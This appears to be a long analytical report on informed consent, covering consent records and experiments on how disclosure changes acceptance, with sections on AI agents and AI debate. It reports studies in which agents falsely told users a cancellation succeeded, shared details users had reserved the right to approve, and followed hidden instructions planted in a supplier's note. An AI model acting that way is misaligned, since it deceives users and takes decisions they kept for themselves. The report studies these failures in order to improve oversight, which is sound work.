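The proof also assumes that the customer takes in everything on the screen, which people often don't. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) describes a system at a consumer technology company that stored which version of the terms each user had accepted. Users spent a median of under four seconds on the acceptance screen.

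Suppose the customer takes in only the first two facts shown after the saving. The company lists the exit fee, the price rise and the £50 credit, in that order. She never gets to the credit, so she calculates −£30 and refuses, although she would accept if she knew all three facts.

With the £20 credit, the error can go the other way. The company lists the credit first, then the fee, then the price rise. She reads only the credit and the fee, calculates £60 and accepts. The only disclosure she refuses is the fee and the price rise without the credit. Adding the credit at the top reverses that refusal, because she then stops reading before the price rise. Every refusal is therefore reversible, even though she would refuse if she knew all three facts.

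In both cases, the equivalence still holds for her answers to what the screen displays. But her answer to the full screen is no longer her informed answer, so we cannot infer from the reversibility of her refusals whether she would accept with full knowledge of the list.

Limited memory could make a dispute endless even when the list of facts is finite. Suppose the credit is £50, the company tells her the facts aloud, and she remembers only the last two. After hearing about the fee and the price rise, she refuses. When the company mentions the credit, she forgets the fee and accepts. If someone then repeats the fee and the price rise, she refuses again, so her final answer depends on who speaks last.

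### The cost of checking everything

Three facts require eight checks, and each additional fact doubles the number. Ten facts make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets. If the company discloses all ten, it can present them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Counting every order of every set gives 9,864,101 possible disclosures, without varying the wording. No customer could answer that many questions, and she could not forget the facts she learned from the first few.

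Software testers have a similar problem when a program has many settings. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that it has not seen a failure involving more than six. Testers can therefore concentrate on small combinations. Ten on/off factors form only 120 groups of three (NIST, 2016). Each group can be set in eight ways, which makes 960 combinations, but a single test covers 120 of them, one for each group.

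The order of events can be covered in the same way. For ten events, two sequences cover both orders of every pair, since the second can be the first in reverse. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, 14 sequences are enough to include every order of any three events, possibly with other events between them, and 72 are enough for any four.

These methods could make studying an acceptance function much less work, but NIST's findings concern software and might not apply to people. For the tariff with the £50 credit, for example, a tester could use just four disclosures, one for each fact alone and one for all three together. For any two of the facts, these four include every combination of disclosing and not disclosing them. But the only one that includes both the fee and the price rise also includes the credit, and the customer accepts all four. The tester would therefore never discover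 that she refuses when she knows about the fee and the price rise but not the credit.

### What existing models record

The acceptance function describes only how information affects an answer. Most of Singh's nine criteria for valid consent concern other things, such as whether the person performed an observable act of consent and intended to give it. A coerced customer might say yes to all eight disclosures, and the coercion would not show in the function.

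The function is more precise than Singh's criterion of truth, which requires true and complete beliefs. A customer who doesn't know about the exit fee and one who doesn't know about the credit both fail this criterion. But if the credit is £20 and each customer knows everything else, only the one who doesn't know about the fee gives an answer that differs from her informed answer.

Singh's paper is unclear about whether truth is an objective criterion. Its table and Singh's later summary group truth with the objective criteria, but its text discusses true beliefs as part of the person's state of mind. Both views seem partly right, since the fee is a fact about the tariff and the customer's knowledge of it is a fact about her. A record needs to include both facts. Singh adds in the summary that software can't establish some of the criteria from a sensor or a direct question, and would need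 an extensive dialogue with the person.

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller formal model for people and software agents. It represents each instance of consent as ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩, for the giver, the receiver, the norms they agree on, the receiver's stated goal and the action. An instance starts in negotiation and becomes active if the parties agree, or deferred if they don't. An active instance can end as honoured, violated, unrealised or open to renegotiation.

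The main example is Facebook's feature for suggesting who appears in a photo. A user authorises Facebook to scan her photo to suggest a tag. If Facebook also stores biometric data from the photo, it goes beyond what she authorised. The model detects this kind of breach well because it specifies both the action and the goal.

The model does not include which facts the giver knew. In the tariff example, the customer, the company, the agreed norms, the goal of supplying her with energy and the act of switching her could be identical in all six cases where she says yes. If the company switches her as agreed, her consent counts as honoured under the model, even if she would have refused with full information. The switch would count as a violation only if the norms included a promise about her total saving. The model could be extended fairly easily, because each authorisation already has an expiry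 condition, and the parties could make hers expire if the price rises.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) specifies the scope of consent in more detail, for robots that pass tasks to one another. Its consent record lists the person, the permitted actions, the places, the period, any exclusions, and whether the robot may delegate the permission. By default, it may not. The record would show whether a robot may enter a bedroom, but not whether the person knew that the robot had a camera.

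In *Consent verification monitoring* (2022), new information can never invalidate old information. This is sensible for a history of events, because whatever the customer learns in April, it remains true that she said yes on 3 March. But her answer can change from yes to no and back as she learns more, so it would be a bad rule for predicting that answer.

All of these models take the proposal as given, but how someone divides it up can also affect the answer. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) compares agents that judge each step of a shared plan separately with agents that judge the plan accumulated so far. Each method permits some plans that the other blocks. A customer who compares each charge separately with the £120 saving will accept both, but she would refuse them together. If she considers the £80 fee on its own, she will refuse it, though she would accept it as part of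 a deal that saves her £40. The paper also proves that choosing the method afresh at each step permits plans that neither method permits alone. Similarly, a company that decides when to ask about single items and when to ask about the whole deal can get acceptances that it could not get by always asking the same way.

Even a complete and accurate acceptance function would only predict the customer's answers, so the company would still need her permission to switch her. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) makes a related point about groups, which is that little resistance to something does not show that people have authorised it.

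### A template for a consent record

Companies already have a specification for consent records, ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023. Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024), in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA*, explain that such a record covers the uses of the data, the parties, and events such as giving or withdrawing consent. It links to the notice the person saw but doesn't have to reproduce how the company presented it. They say the record alone is not enough to determine whether consent was valid. In terms of the acceptance function, it records the proposal and the answer well but may contain little about the wording and order.

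Kadaboina proposes a more detailed record for software agents that accept another agent's terms. The record identifies the exact version of the terms and states, for every clause, whether the agent understood it and whether the agent disputes it. An agent therefore can't accept the terms while silently ignoring a clause. But the record covers only what the other party included in its terms. If the energy company leaves out the exit fee, the agent can truthfully report that it understood every clause and still not know about the fee.

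A better record would start with a list of facts, including any the company did not disclose. For the tariff with the £20 credit, it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal and scope | Switch the customer to the new tariff for 12 months; no permission to share her data |
| Answer | Yes, by button, on 3 March |
| Wording and order | Exact copy of the screen, version 4 |
| Facts the company disclosed | £120 saving |
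| Facts the company knew but left out | £80 exit fee, £70 price rise, £20 credit |
| Unknown facts | Whether a second price rise will follow: unknown. Whether she qualifies for a cheaper tariff: unknown, because nobody checked |
| What she took in | Unknown; she spent four seconds on the screen |
| Predicted effect of the missing facts | Fee and price rise together: no. Any one fact alone: still yes. All three: no |
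| Basis for the prediction | Assumes that she accepts any positive total; nobody has asked her |
| Not tested | Other wordings and orders |
| Conditions other than information | Refusing took one click; capacity unknown |
| When to ask again | If the price or terms change, or if she withdraws |

Whoever fills in the record should write "unknown" instead of leaving a cell blank, because a reader might take a blank to mean there was nothing to report. They should also distinguish "no effect found" from "not tested". Some relevant facts will be missing because nobody has thought of them, but the record can show who drew up the list and where they looked.

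The last row matters most for AI agents, which may turn one request into many actions by several services. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent in such cases can't be static. It warns that when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, the withdrawal may not reach every agent involved. Kadaboina's proposal requires an agent to consent again when the terms change. It can also require new consent when the agent's model, tools or instructions change, since the new version might interpret a clause differently.

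A company that fills in its own record has a reason to leave out damaging facts. Kadaboina admits that an agent could falsely report that it understood a clause, but argues that a false entry is clearer evidence of bad faith than silence. This seems right for the exit fee, because the company's own price list would contradict a record that omitted it. A claim that something was unknown is harder to disprove. Dougherty's standard would help because it covers what the company should have known. For each unknown fact, the record could state whether a reasonable check would have revealed it.

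The company could misuse even an honest record. The table of eight disclosures shows which omissions will lead to a yes, and a record for each customer would show which ones work on that customer. The predicted effects would therefore be safer with an independent auditor than with the company's sales staff.

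## How is the effect of information on acceptance measured?

The consent record for the tariff with the £20 credit includes a prediction that the customer would refuse if she knew about the exit fee and the price rise. That prediction depends on an assumption about how she adds up costs. Asking her now wouldn't show whether it is right, because she has already signed up and her answer might reflect regret. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing groups of people who receive different facts.

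### The basic experiment

Suppose the energy company recruits 1,000 people who are considering the tariff. A computer picks half of them at random to see only the advertisement, and the others also see the exit fee and the price rise. The tariff, the buttons and the number of clicks needed to refuse are the same for everyone. If 55% of the first group accept and 43% of the second group do, the best estimate is that showing people the fee and the price rise lowered acceptance by 12 percentage points.

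Random selection makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as income and patience. If the company instead compared customers who opened the small print with those who didn't, it could not tell whether a difference in acceptance came from the small print or from how careful the customers were.

The 12 points are a net figure. Learning of the charges may turn some people from yes to no and a few from no to yes, perhaps because those few distrust an offer with no drawbacks. The share who turn to no, minus the share who turn to yes, is 12 points. At least 12% of customers therefore turn to no, but the share could be as high as 55% if everyone who accepts on the advertisement would refuse with the extra facts and another 43% of customers would turn from no to yes. The experiment can show that the facts matter to some people, but not which people. That is enough to criticise the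 advertisement, but if a particular customer disputes her own consent, the experiment gives only a probability that the facts would have changed her answer.

Researchers sometimes avoid this by testing each person twice. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a study in which 16 people used two interfaces to control what an AI agent could do. Each person did three tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied which interface came first. This method works for interfaces because people can switch between them, but it works badly for facts, since a customer who has read about the exit fee can't forget it before answering again.

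The company can also test several facts at once by tossing a separate coin for each fact and each customer to decide whether to show it. This would reveal the joint effect of the exit fee and the price rise, which testing one fact at a time would miss. If everyone accepts any positive total, all the customers who don't see the fee will accept, but only about half of those who see it will, because the other half also see the price rise. The price rise has the same effect, and the credit has none. To establish that the fee matters only alongside the price rise, the company must compare the fee's effect on customers who see the price rise with its effect on those who don't. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size.

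An experiment on how information affects acceptance has to record whether the person being asked accepts. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) instead measured onlookers' judgments. In the experiment, 376 people in the UK read a conversation between a patient called Robin and whoever was seeking consent to gallbladder surgery. The transcript was the same for everyone, but it was attributed to an AI app, a junior doctor or the surgeon. In the AI group, 63% strongly agreed that the consent was valid, compared with 89% for the junior doctor and 86% for the surgeon, although Robin could use the app for two weeks and had only ten minutes with either doctor. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, whether Robin could justifiably sue over a complication. In the surgeon group, the median rating was 10 if the surgeon had mentioned the complication beforehand and 75 if not. These results show that onlookers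 care about disclosure and about who provides it, but they don't show whether Robin would have refused the surgery.

Experiments also need to include proposals that people should accept. If every proposal were a bad deal, a screen covered in red warnings could make everybody refuse, and would then look like the best way to inform them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which each participant dealt with 18 actions by an AI agent. Eleven were necessary for the task, and a good interface should let those through while stopping the seven that went beyond what the user wanted.

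### More facts or better organisation?

An AI agent's request for permission can look harmless if the person sees only the next step. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the full invoices into a file. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, but the file contains more than the totals she agreed to send.

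In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer decided on six unsafe requests and six benign ones. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second gave its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence, with a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It did not indicate whether the action broke the user's instruction.

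| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

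Between the simplest screen and the last one, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 30.8 points but approvals of benign requests fell by only 5.8, so the better-informed volunteers were not just refusing more of everything.

Most of the improvement came with additional facts. Adding the instruction, the log and the exact details reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 points. Organising the same facts better reduced them by a further 8.3 points, or 7.9 after Hossain and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the type of task. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so organisation may have helped a lot or not at all. When a chain of earlier steps made a request unsafe, volunteers approved it 7 times out of 30 with either screen.

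This comparison tests the effect of framing, because only the presentation of the facts changes. The study is weak evidence about that effect. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis, and they don't say whether they assigned volunteers to screens at random. The volunteers were also judging an imaginary user's instruction rather than protecting their own invoices.

Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which would be alarming in a real agent. Suppose instead that 10 in every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve at the rates in the table. Compared with the short description, the screen organised by consequence would prevent about three unsafe approvals but lead people to refuse about 58 more benign requests. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar entries.

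People who see many harmless requests may also stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example naming a script without describing what it would do to the user's files. A volunteer who considers 12 requests in 20 minutes is probably far more attentive than someone answering their 200th prompt of the day.

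### How many people does an experiment need?

Hossain and colleagues could not settle the question about organisation because they had too few volunteers. Researchers can estimate how many they need in advance. They usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it really exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. To detect a fall in acceptance from 55% to 43%, the number of independent decisions in each group is roughly

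n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.43 × 0.57) / (0.55 − 0.43)² ≈ 268

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much individual answers vary. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. To detect the fall from 32.5% to 24.2% that came with better organisation, each group needs about 455 independent decisions.

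Hossain and colleagues had 120 decisions about unsafe requests for each screen, but these were not independent, because a trusting person tends to approve several. If a person makes *m* decisions and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, they provide about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent decisions. With six decisions and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, that is 6 / 2 = 3, so the 120 decisions would count as only 60. Detecting the fall from 55% to 43% would then take about 90 people per screen, and detecting the effect of organisation about 152. Any positive correlation raises the number of people needed. Their statistical model allows for repeated decisions, which is partly why their interval is so wide.

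A researcher studying consent to surgery or a loan usually gets one answer per person, so detecting a 12-point fall in acceptance between two groups would take at least 536 people. Testing all eight possible disclosures for the tariff, with a separate group of 268 for each, would take 2,144. A lender with thousands of applicants a week could easily run this experiment, but an independent researcher might struggle to pay for it.

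### Putting an omitted fact back

Another approach starts from conversations that went wrong. In a shop's customer service chat, a user wanted to remove a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop's system could only cancel the whole order. The user kept the order when one agent explained this, but confirmed the cancellation when another agent didn't mention it.

In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether restoring omitted facts changes what happens. They collected 214 pairs of dialogues about shopping or flights. Each pair had a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, and only in the failed attempt did the agent have to write out private reasoning before each step. In the failed dialogue, they found the user's last decision before the agent first changed anything, such as an order or a booking. They had a model rewrite the agent's message at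 that point to include relevant facts from the successful dialogue, then reran the rest of the conversation.

A rerun can go better by chance, and a longer message might make the user more careful whatever it contains. The researchers therefore also reran the dialogues with wordier messages that contained none of the missing facts. Among cases where the agent's first action had originally been wrong, it was correct in 11.7% with the missing facts and 6.1% with the wordier messages. The apparent effect of the facts was therefore 5.6 percentage points, about half of what a comparison with the original failures alone would suggest.

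Final success rates barely differed, at 20.3% of dialogues with the missing facts and 19.0% with the extra words. On the shopping tasks, one of the two models succeeded less often with the missing facts (11.6%) than with the extra words (25.9%). Final success is a noisier measure than the first change, because an agent can make a correct first change and still fail later. Results were better when the researchers restored facts drawn from the agent's reasoning in a later successful attempt. This corrected 16.4% of first actions and led 25.6% of dialogues to succeed, which suggests that the choice of facts matters a good deal.

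The facts most often missing from failed dialogues were corrections of a user's mistaken belief and limits on what the user could do, such as the rule about whole orders. A disclosure rule for service agents could reasonably start with these. But the experiment measured whether the agent took the right action, not whether the user changed a yes to a no. The user was also an AI model, GPT-4.1, which may not react to an omitted fact as a person would.

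### Testing comprehension before consent

Frischmann and Rajtmajer want companies to produce evidence that people understand important terms before agreeing to them. They and their colleagues have tried this with parents. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 293 American parents of children aged three to eight to read the same privacy policy in one of six ways. The policy was for a children's learning website that the researchers had built. Parents then answered six questions from memory and needed five correct answers to pass.

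In three groups, parents could consent regardless of their score. In the other three, parents who failed saw which answers were wrong, reviewed the material and tried again. If they failed a second time, they could not consent.

| How parents saw the policy | Passed first time | Passed by the second attempt | Median time, first attempt | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17.4% | No second attempt | 122 seconds | 17.4% |
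| Key terms highlighted | 19.1% | No second attempt | 121 seconds | 19.1% |
| Highlights and short explanations | 20.8% | 35.4% | 117 seconds | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 41.7% | 54.2% | 152 seconds | 31.2% |
| Highlights, in timed sections | 30.6% | No second attempt | 162 seconds | 24.5% |
| Highlights and explanations, in timed sections | 14.5% | 43.6% | 138 seconds | 43.6% |

The slides seemed to work best, perhaps because parents encountered the key terms twice. But after Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no version had a reliably higher pass rate than plain text. The only reliable difference was between the slides and the version with explanations in timed sections. The timed version had the lowest first-time pass rate, so more effort did not consistently produce more understanding.

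Of the 113 parents who retook the test, 75 improved their score but only 29 passed. They answered the same questions both times, so some may have learned the answers without understanding the policy. In the three groups where parents had to pass, 84 of 151 never did, and a real website with that requirement would have denied them access. The hardest question was about the clause that sends disputes to binding arbitration instead of a court. Only 32.4% of parents answered it correctly on their first try, although the clause is probably one of the terms they would most need to know about if something went wrong.

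Asking people whether they understood the website's privacy terms would not have revealed the problem. Across the groups, about 85% agreed that they did, but only about a third had passed the quiz by then.

Among parents who could consent whatever their quiz score, 97.3% of those who failed and 96.9% of those who passed consented. A record of their consent would therefore be almost no evidence of whether they understood the policy.

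Understanding may still affect consent. Parents chose how carefully to read, so those who passed may differ from those who failed in other ways. Their decisions were also hypothetical, since no child was going to use the website. Above all, the policy seems to have contained little that parents objected to. An experiment on consent needs both proposals that informed people will refuse and proposals they should accept. If some parents had read a version that allowed the website to sell their child's location, the study could have tested whether those who understood it refused.

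Dropout is another difficulty, since 914 of the 1,207 people who began the study didn't finish. Most left near the start, but if the slower versions drove more parents away, those who stayed would be unusually patient and the figures for burden would be too low. On a commercial website, leaving is a form of refusal, so an experiment should count it as an outcome.

### Can AI models replace the people?

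Recruiting hundreds of people to test each wording and combination of facts is expensive. A lender could instead prompt a language model to simulate 10,000 loan applicants and, in an afternoon, collect answers about which disclosures would change the applicants' decisions.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, repeated 30 tests from 15 published studies of security and privacy, with language models in place of people. They gave each of 12 models descriptions of people whose age, sex, education and income matched those of the original participants. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64, where 100 was meant to indicate perfect agreement with the human results.

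The 11 tests of behaviour matter most here, because each changed one feature of a situation and measured whether people acted differently. Models did worst on these, with an average of 56. That is lower than it sounds, since the scoring gives 50 to a simulation in which the change has no effect at all. For an effect in the right direction, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(*r*) / ln(100)

where *r* is how many times more common the behaviour is in the condition where the original study found more of it. The median score, about 51.5, corresponds to *r* ≈ 1.15, so the simulated behaviour was typically only 15% more common.

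The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect, so a simulation that greatly exaggerates the effect scores higher than one that gets it right. A score of 95 requires the behaviour to be about 63 times more common in one condition than in the other. Such a score shows that the simulation got the direction of the effect right, but a lender couldn't use it to estimate how many real applicants would refuse.

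Small choices by the researcher could decide the result. One test with simulated people was based on a study in which people revealed more about themselves when a website linked to its privacy policy. The researchers gave some simulated people a general description of their attitude to privacy, and nearly all of these gave false information with or without the link. Of the 100 given a description tailored to the situation, all gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. A lender that could choose the description could choose the result, much as it can by choosing the wording of a real disclosure.

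Larger models did not reliably do better, and extra reasoning didn't help. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, are no longer the best available. Current ones might do better, but the comparison gives no reason to assume so. A capable model may be a poor substitute for a person because it reasons too carefully. It takes in every line of a disclosure, whereas the parents who saw the plain privacy policy spent a median of ten seconds on it. If a simulated applicant notices the line about pharmacy payments, the lender learns little about a real applicant who would scroll past it.

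Simulations are useful for suggesting which facts to test on people. For example, they might show that applicants could object to an inference about their health, a possibility the lender's staff had never considered. The researchers recommend using simulations to generate hypotheses but caution against using them to estimate the size of an effect. An experiment with real applicants would still have to establish whether knowing about the inference changes their answers.

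### Does an agent's yes show what its user would accept?

An AI agent that books a hotel accepts a price, a set of terms and a request for personal details. Experiments can partly show whether its acceptance reflects its user's wishes. These experiments are easier to run on agents than on people, because a researcher can erase an agent's memory of a fact and make the same proposal again.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 AI models on tasks such as booking flights and renting apartments. Each model was given its user's request, standing instructions, past preferences and personal details. The instructions were to choose the cheapest option that met the user's requirements, share only what the service needed, and ask before sharing two particular details. One computer program simulated the user and another the booking website. Liu ran each of 192 situations in a standard version and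 in nine variants that each changed one thing, so that any consistent difference in a model's behaviour was due to that change.

An agent succeeded if it made the right booking, respected the user's limits and reported truthfully what it had done. The models' success rates ranged from 2% to 82%, while a simple program that followed the rules succeeded every time. So for most models, an agent's acceptance was poor evidence of what its user wanted.

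Agents also responded to the website's design. When a form included two extra fields marked "recommended", the share of bookings in which an agent sent details that the service didn't need rose from 2.4% to 58%. A "Sponsored" label raised the share that chose the promoted option only from 11% to 12%. An agent could therefore fill in optional fields for a user who always leaves them blank. Its acceptance would reflect how the model treats forms, and the website's owner could learn this by testing the model, without knowing anything about the user.

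In 22% of the standard bookings, agents shared a detail that the user had told them to ask about first. Across all versions, the service needed the detail in nearly 98% of such failures, and Liu had programmed the user to agree when it did. The agents were therefore almost always right about what the user would have said, but they still took a decision that she had reserved for herself. In Enoch's terms, they acted in line with her wishes but not her sovereignty. Checking only whether the agents' choices matched the user's would not have revealed this.

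In another set of tasks, users asked agents to cancel a subscription, and the website responded with discounts and offers to pause it. When the user had ruled out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted an offer or a pause in 168 of 1,343 attempts, all by four of the models. These agents seem to have treated a request to cancel as leaving room for a better deal. Some users would welcome that and others would be furious, and the agent couldn't know which without asking.

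A user can't correct a decision she doesn't know about. In 440 attempts, the website put obstacles in the way and the agent failed to cancel. In 184 of these, the agent told the user it had succeeded. If a company then treated the user's silence as acceptance, it would be relying on a false report.

Asking more questions would help only up to a point. A rule-following program that asked before every step also succeeded every time, but it asked roughly two unnecessary questions per task. Its simulated user answered each one accurately and never got tired. Real users might start approving everything, and their answers would then reveal little more than the agent's own answers. Liu tested only models with publicly available weights, mostly with extended reasoning turned off, so the failure rates may not apply to the strongest commercial agents.

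Researchers have to ask real users what they would accept. At the end of the study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants reviewed every action the agent had carried out and marked it as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. This identifies unwanted actions but misses useful ones the agent never carried out. People may also be more forgiving of an action already done than they would have been beforehand. A stronger test would interrupt a random sample of tasks just before the agent accepts, give the user the facts the agent has, and record whether she would accept before she learns what the agent was about to choose.

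## Can an opponent find the fact that would have changed the answer?

An experiment can measure the effect of a fact only if somebody has thought to test it. An energy company that leaves the exit fee out of its advertisement has little reason to learn what customers would do if they knew about it, and a customer can't ask about a charge she has never heard of. One remedy is to appoint an opponent, a person or AI system whose task is to find true facts that would reverse an acceptance.

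### A test with a challenger

The test could run as follows for the tariff that saves £120 but has an £80 exit fee, a £70 price rise and a £20 credit.

1. The company submits its offer and an exact copy of the screen that customers see. It can't change either during the test.
2. The challenger searches the same records that the company has, such as the price list, the contract and any earlier tests of the screen. It submits a set of omitted facts, here the fee and the price rise. It can also submit a wording that it considers fairer.
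3. An independent checker confirms that the facts are true and concern this offer, and that any new wording has the same content as the old one.
4. The company replies with further true facts, here the credit, and the checker verifies those too.
5. The customer answers again, knowing everything that both sides have submitted.

She now calculates a loss of £10 and refuses. If the credit had been £50, the company's reply would have led her to accept again. The challenger must be allowed to submit several facts together, because neither charge alone changes her answer. It should also search for facts that would turn a no into a yes, since people can refuse out of ignorance too.

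A randomised experiment on similar people who haven't signed up is often better, because regret doesn't affect their answers. One group sees the original screen, another sees it with both sides' additions, and a third sees it with equally long additions that contain no new facts. One test covers thousands of customers, but it tests the company's screen rather than any individual's consent.

Both sides need to know in advance what counts as failure. For an individual, failure could mean changing from yes to no and still saying no after the company's last reply. For a panel, it could mean a fall in acceptance larger than an agreed margin, such as five percentage points. If rewording alone produces the fall, some acceptances depend on the company's choice of words, even though the company has not hidden anything. Both wordings may be slanted, so the remedy might be to show customers both.

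Dougherty's account of duties to disclose suggests who should bear the cost of a failure. If the company knew about the exit fee, or should have known, it should let customers leave without paying it and refund what they have lost. If nobody could reasonably have known the fact, as with the skis that had belonged to Stalin, the company has done nothing wrong but should ask its customers again. A challenger that submits false claims should pay for the time spent checking them.

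Deciding who should lose is harder when the checker can't establish whether a claim is true. If the challenger always loses, the company benefits from keeping poor records. The company should therefore normally lose when the doubt is about its own prices or software, because only the company can keep better records of them.

A challenger that the company hires and can dismiss has a reason to find little, while one paid for each refusal has a reason to frighten people. It seems better to pay the challenger for verified facts that still change people's answers after the company has replied. Access to records also raises a privacy problem, since a challenger investigating the lender's use of pharmacy payments might see those payments. It could instead work with invented applicants, or with real ones who have agreed to let it see their records.

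### Can customers force disclosure by themselves?

A challenger might be unnecessary if customers treated silence as bad news. Suppose each energy company charges an exit fee of £0, £40, £80 or £120, and a customer thinks each fee is equally likely. Every company can prove its fee at no cost. The customer signs a longer contract when she expects a lower fee.

If all the companies kept quiet, the customer would expect the average fee of £60. The company with no fee would therefore prove that it has none. Silence would then suggest a fee of £40, £80 or £120, with an average of £80, so the £40 company would also disclose. That would leave an average of £100, and the £80 company would disclose too. Only the £120 company would stay silent, and the customer could work out that its fee was £120. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the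 argument in 1981.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that voluntary disclosure can fail when the customer can only buy or not buy, which is how most requests for consent work. Suppose four companies charge fees of £0, £40, £80 and £160, the tariff saves £120, and there are no other charges. The average fee is £70, so a customer who hears nothing expects to gain £50 and accepts. The company with no fee has no reason to prove it, because she will accept anyway. The companies can all stay silent, and the customer of the £160 company accepts and loses £40.

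If customers instead assume that silence means a £160 fee, the other three companies disclose and the £160 company makes no sales. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Scepticism protects customers in this example, but nothing guarantees it.

Titova and Zhang's analysis implies that the customer's only mistakes in such an equilibrium are to accept offers she would refuse if informed. A company whose offer an informed customer would definitely accept can always reveal everything, so it never loses the sale. Titova and Zhang also prove that, if the facts vary continuously and the choice is yes or no, a company that learns the facts and then chooses which true statements to make can sometimes do as well as one that commits to a reporting rule beforehand, as in Bayesian persuasion. A lender therefore may not need to design a test in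 advance to profit from selective disclosure.

Unravelling can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes two that economists identified in the 1980s. If disclosure is costly, companies with middling offers may not bother, and if a company might not know the fact, customers can't distinguish concealment from ignorance. A lender that has never checked what its software infers looks like one that checked and kept quiet. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) discusses another obstacle, that some facts are only partly verifiable. A lender can prove its fee by showing a price list, but it may struggle to prove that its software ignores applicants' health.

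Real people also tend to be too trusting. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who takes out three loans in her life gets very little feedback of this kind.

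### When opponents are enough

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the parties want. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge or sophistication.

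Opposition helps when the choice is yes or no. Suppose the company wants the customer to accept an offer, the challenger wants her to refuse, and both can prove every relevant fact. If she is about to accept an offer she would refuse with full information, the challenger can change her answer by disclosing everything. The company can do the same if she is about to refuse an offer she would accept with full information. She doesn't need to know what to ask, because whichever side would gain from her knowing everything will tell her. The argument is closely related to the proof that someone accepts on a full list of facts exactly when further facts could reverse any refusal.

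*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that two persuaders who want opposite answers to such a question are in a zero-sum game. One side's gain is the other's loss, so they have no shared interest in hiding anything. A real company could create a shared interest by paying the challenger to keep quiet.

Competitors often share an interest in keeping a fact hidden. If two lenders both raise interest rates for customers with large pharmacy bills, neither will want to draw attention to the practice, even if they compete on price. A consumer organisation or a regulator would make a better challenger than a rival lender, but it would still need the lender's records to find the facts to disclose.

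The argument also works only if the customer takes in everything she hears, and real users often don't. A challenger that has to choose a few facts, and a panel that shows whether people take them in, would be more useful than two opponents who each hand over a complete file.

### AI debate

AI debate is the closest method that researchers have tested extensively. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too complicated to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the agents for winning.

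An opponent may help because judging a dispute can be easier than answering the original question. Suppose a lender claims that its software doesn't use health data. The challenger points to a data field for pharmacy spending, the lender replies that the pricing program never reads that field, and the challenger produces a log showing that it does. The checker only has to read one line of the log and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

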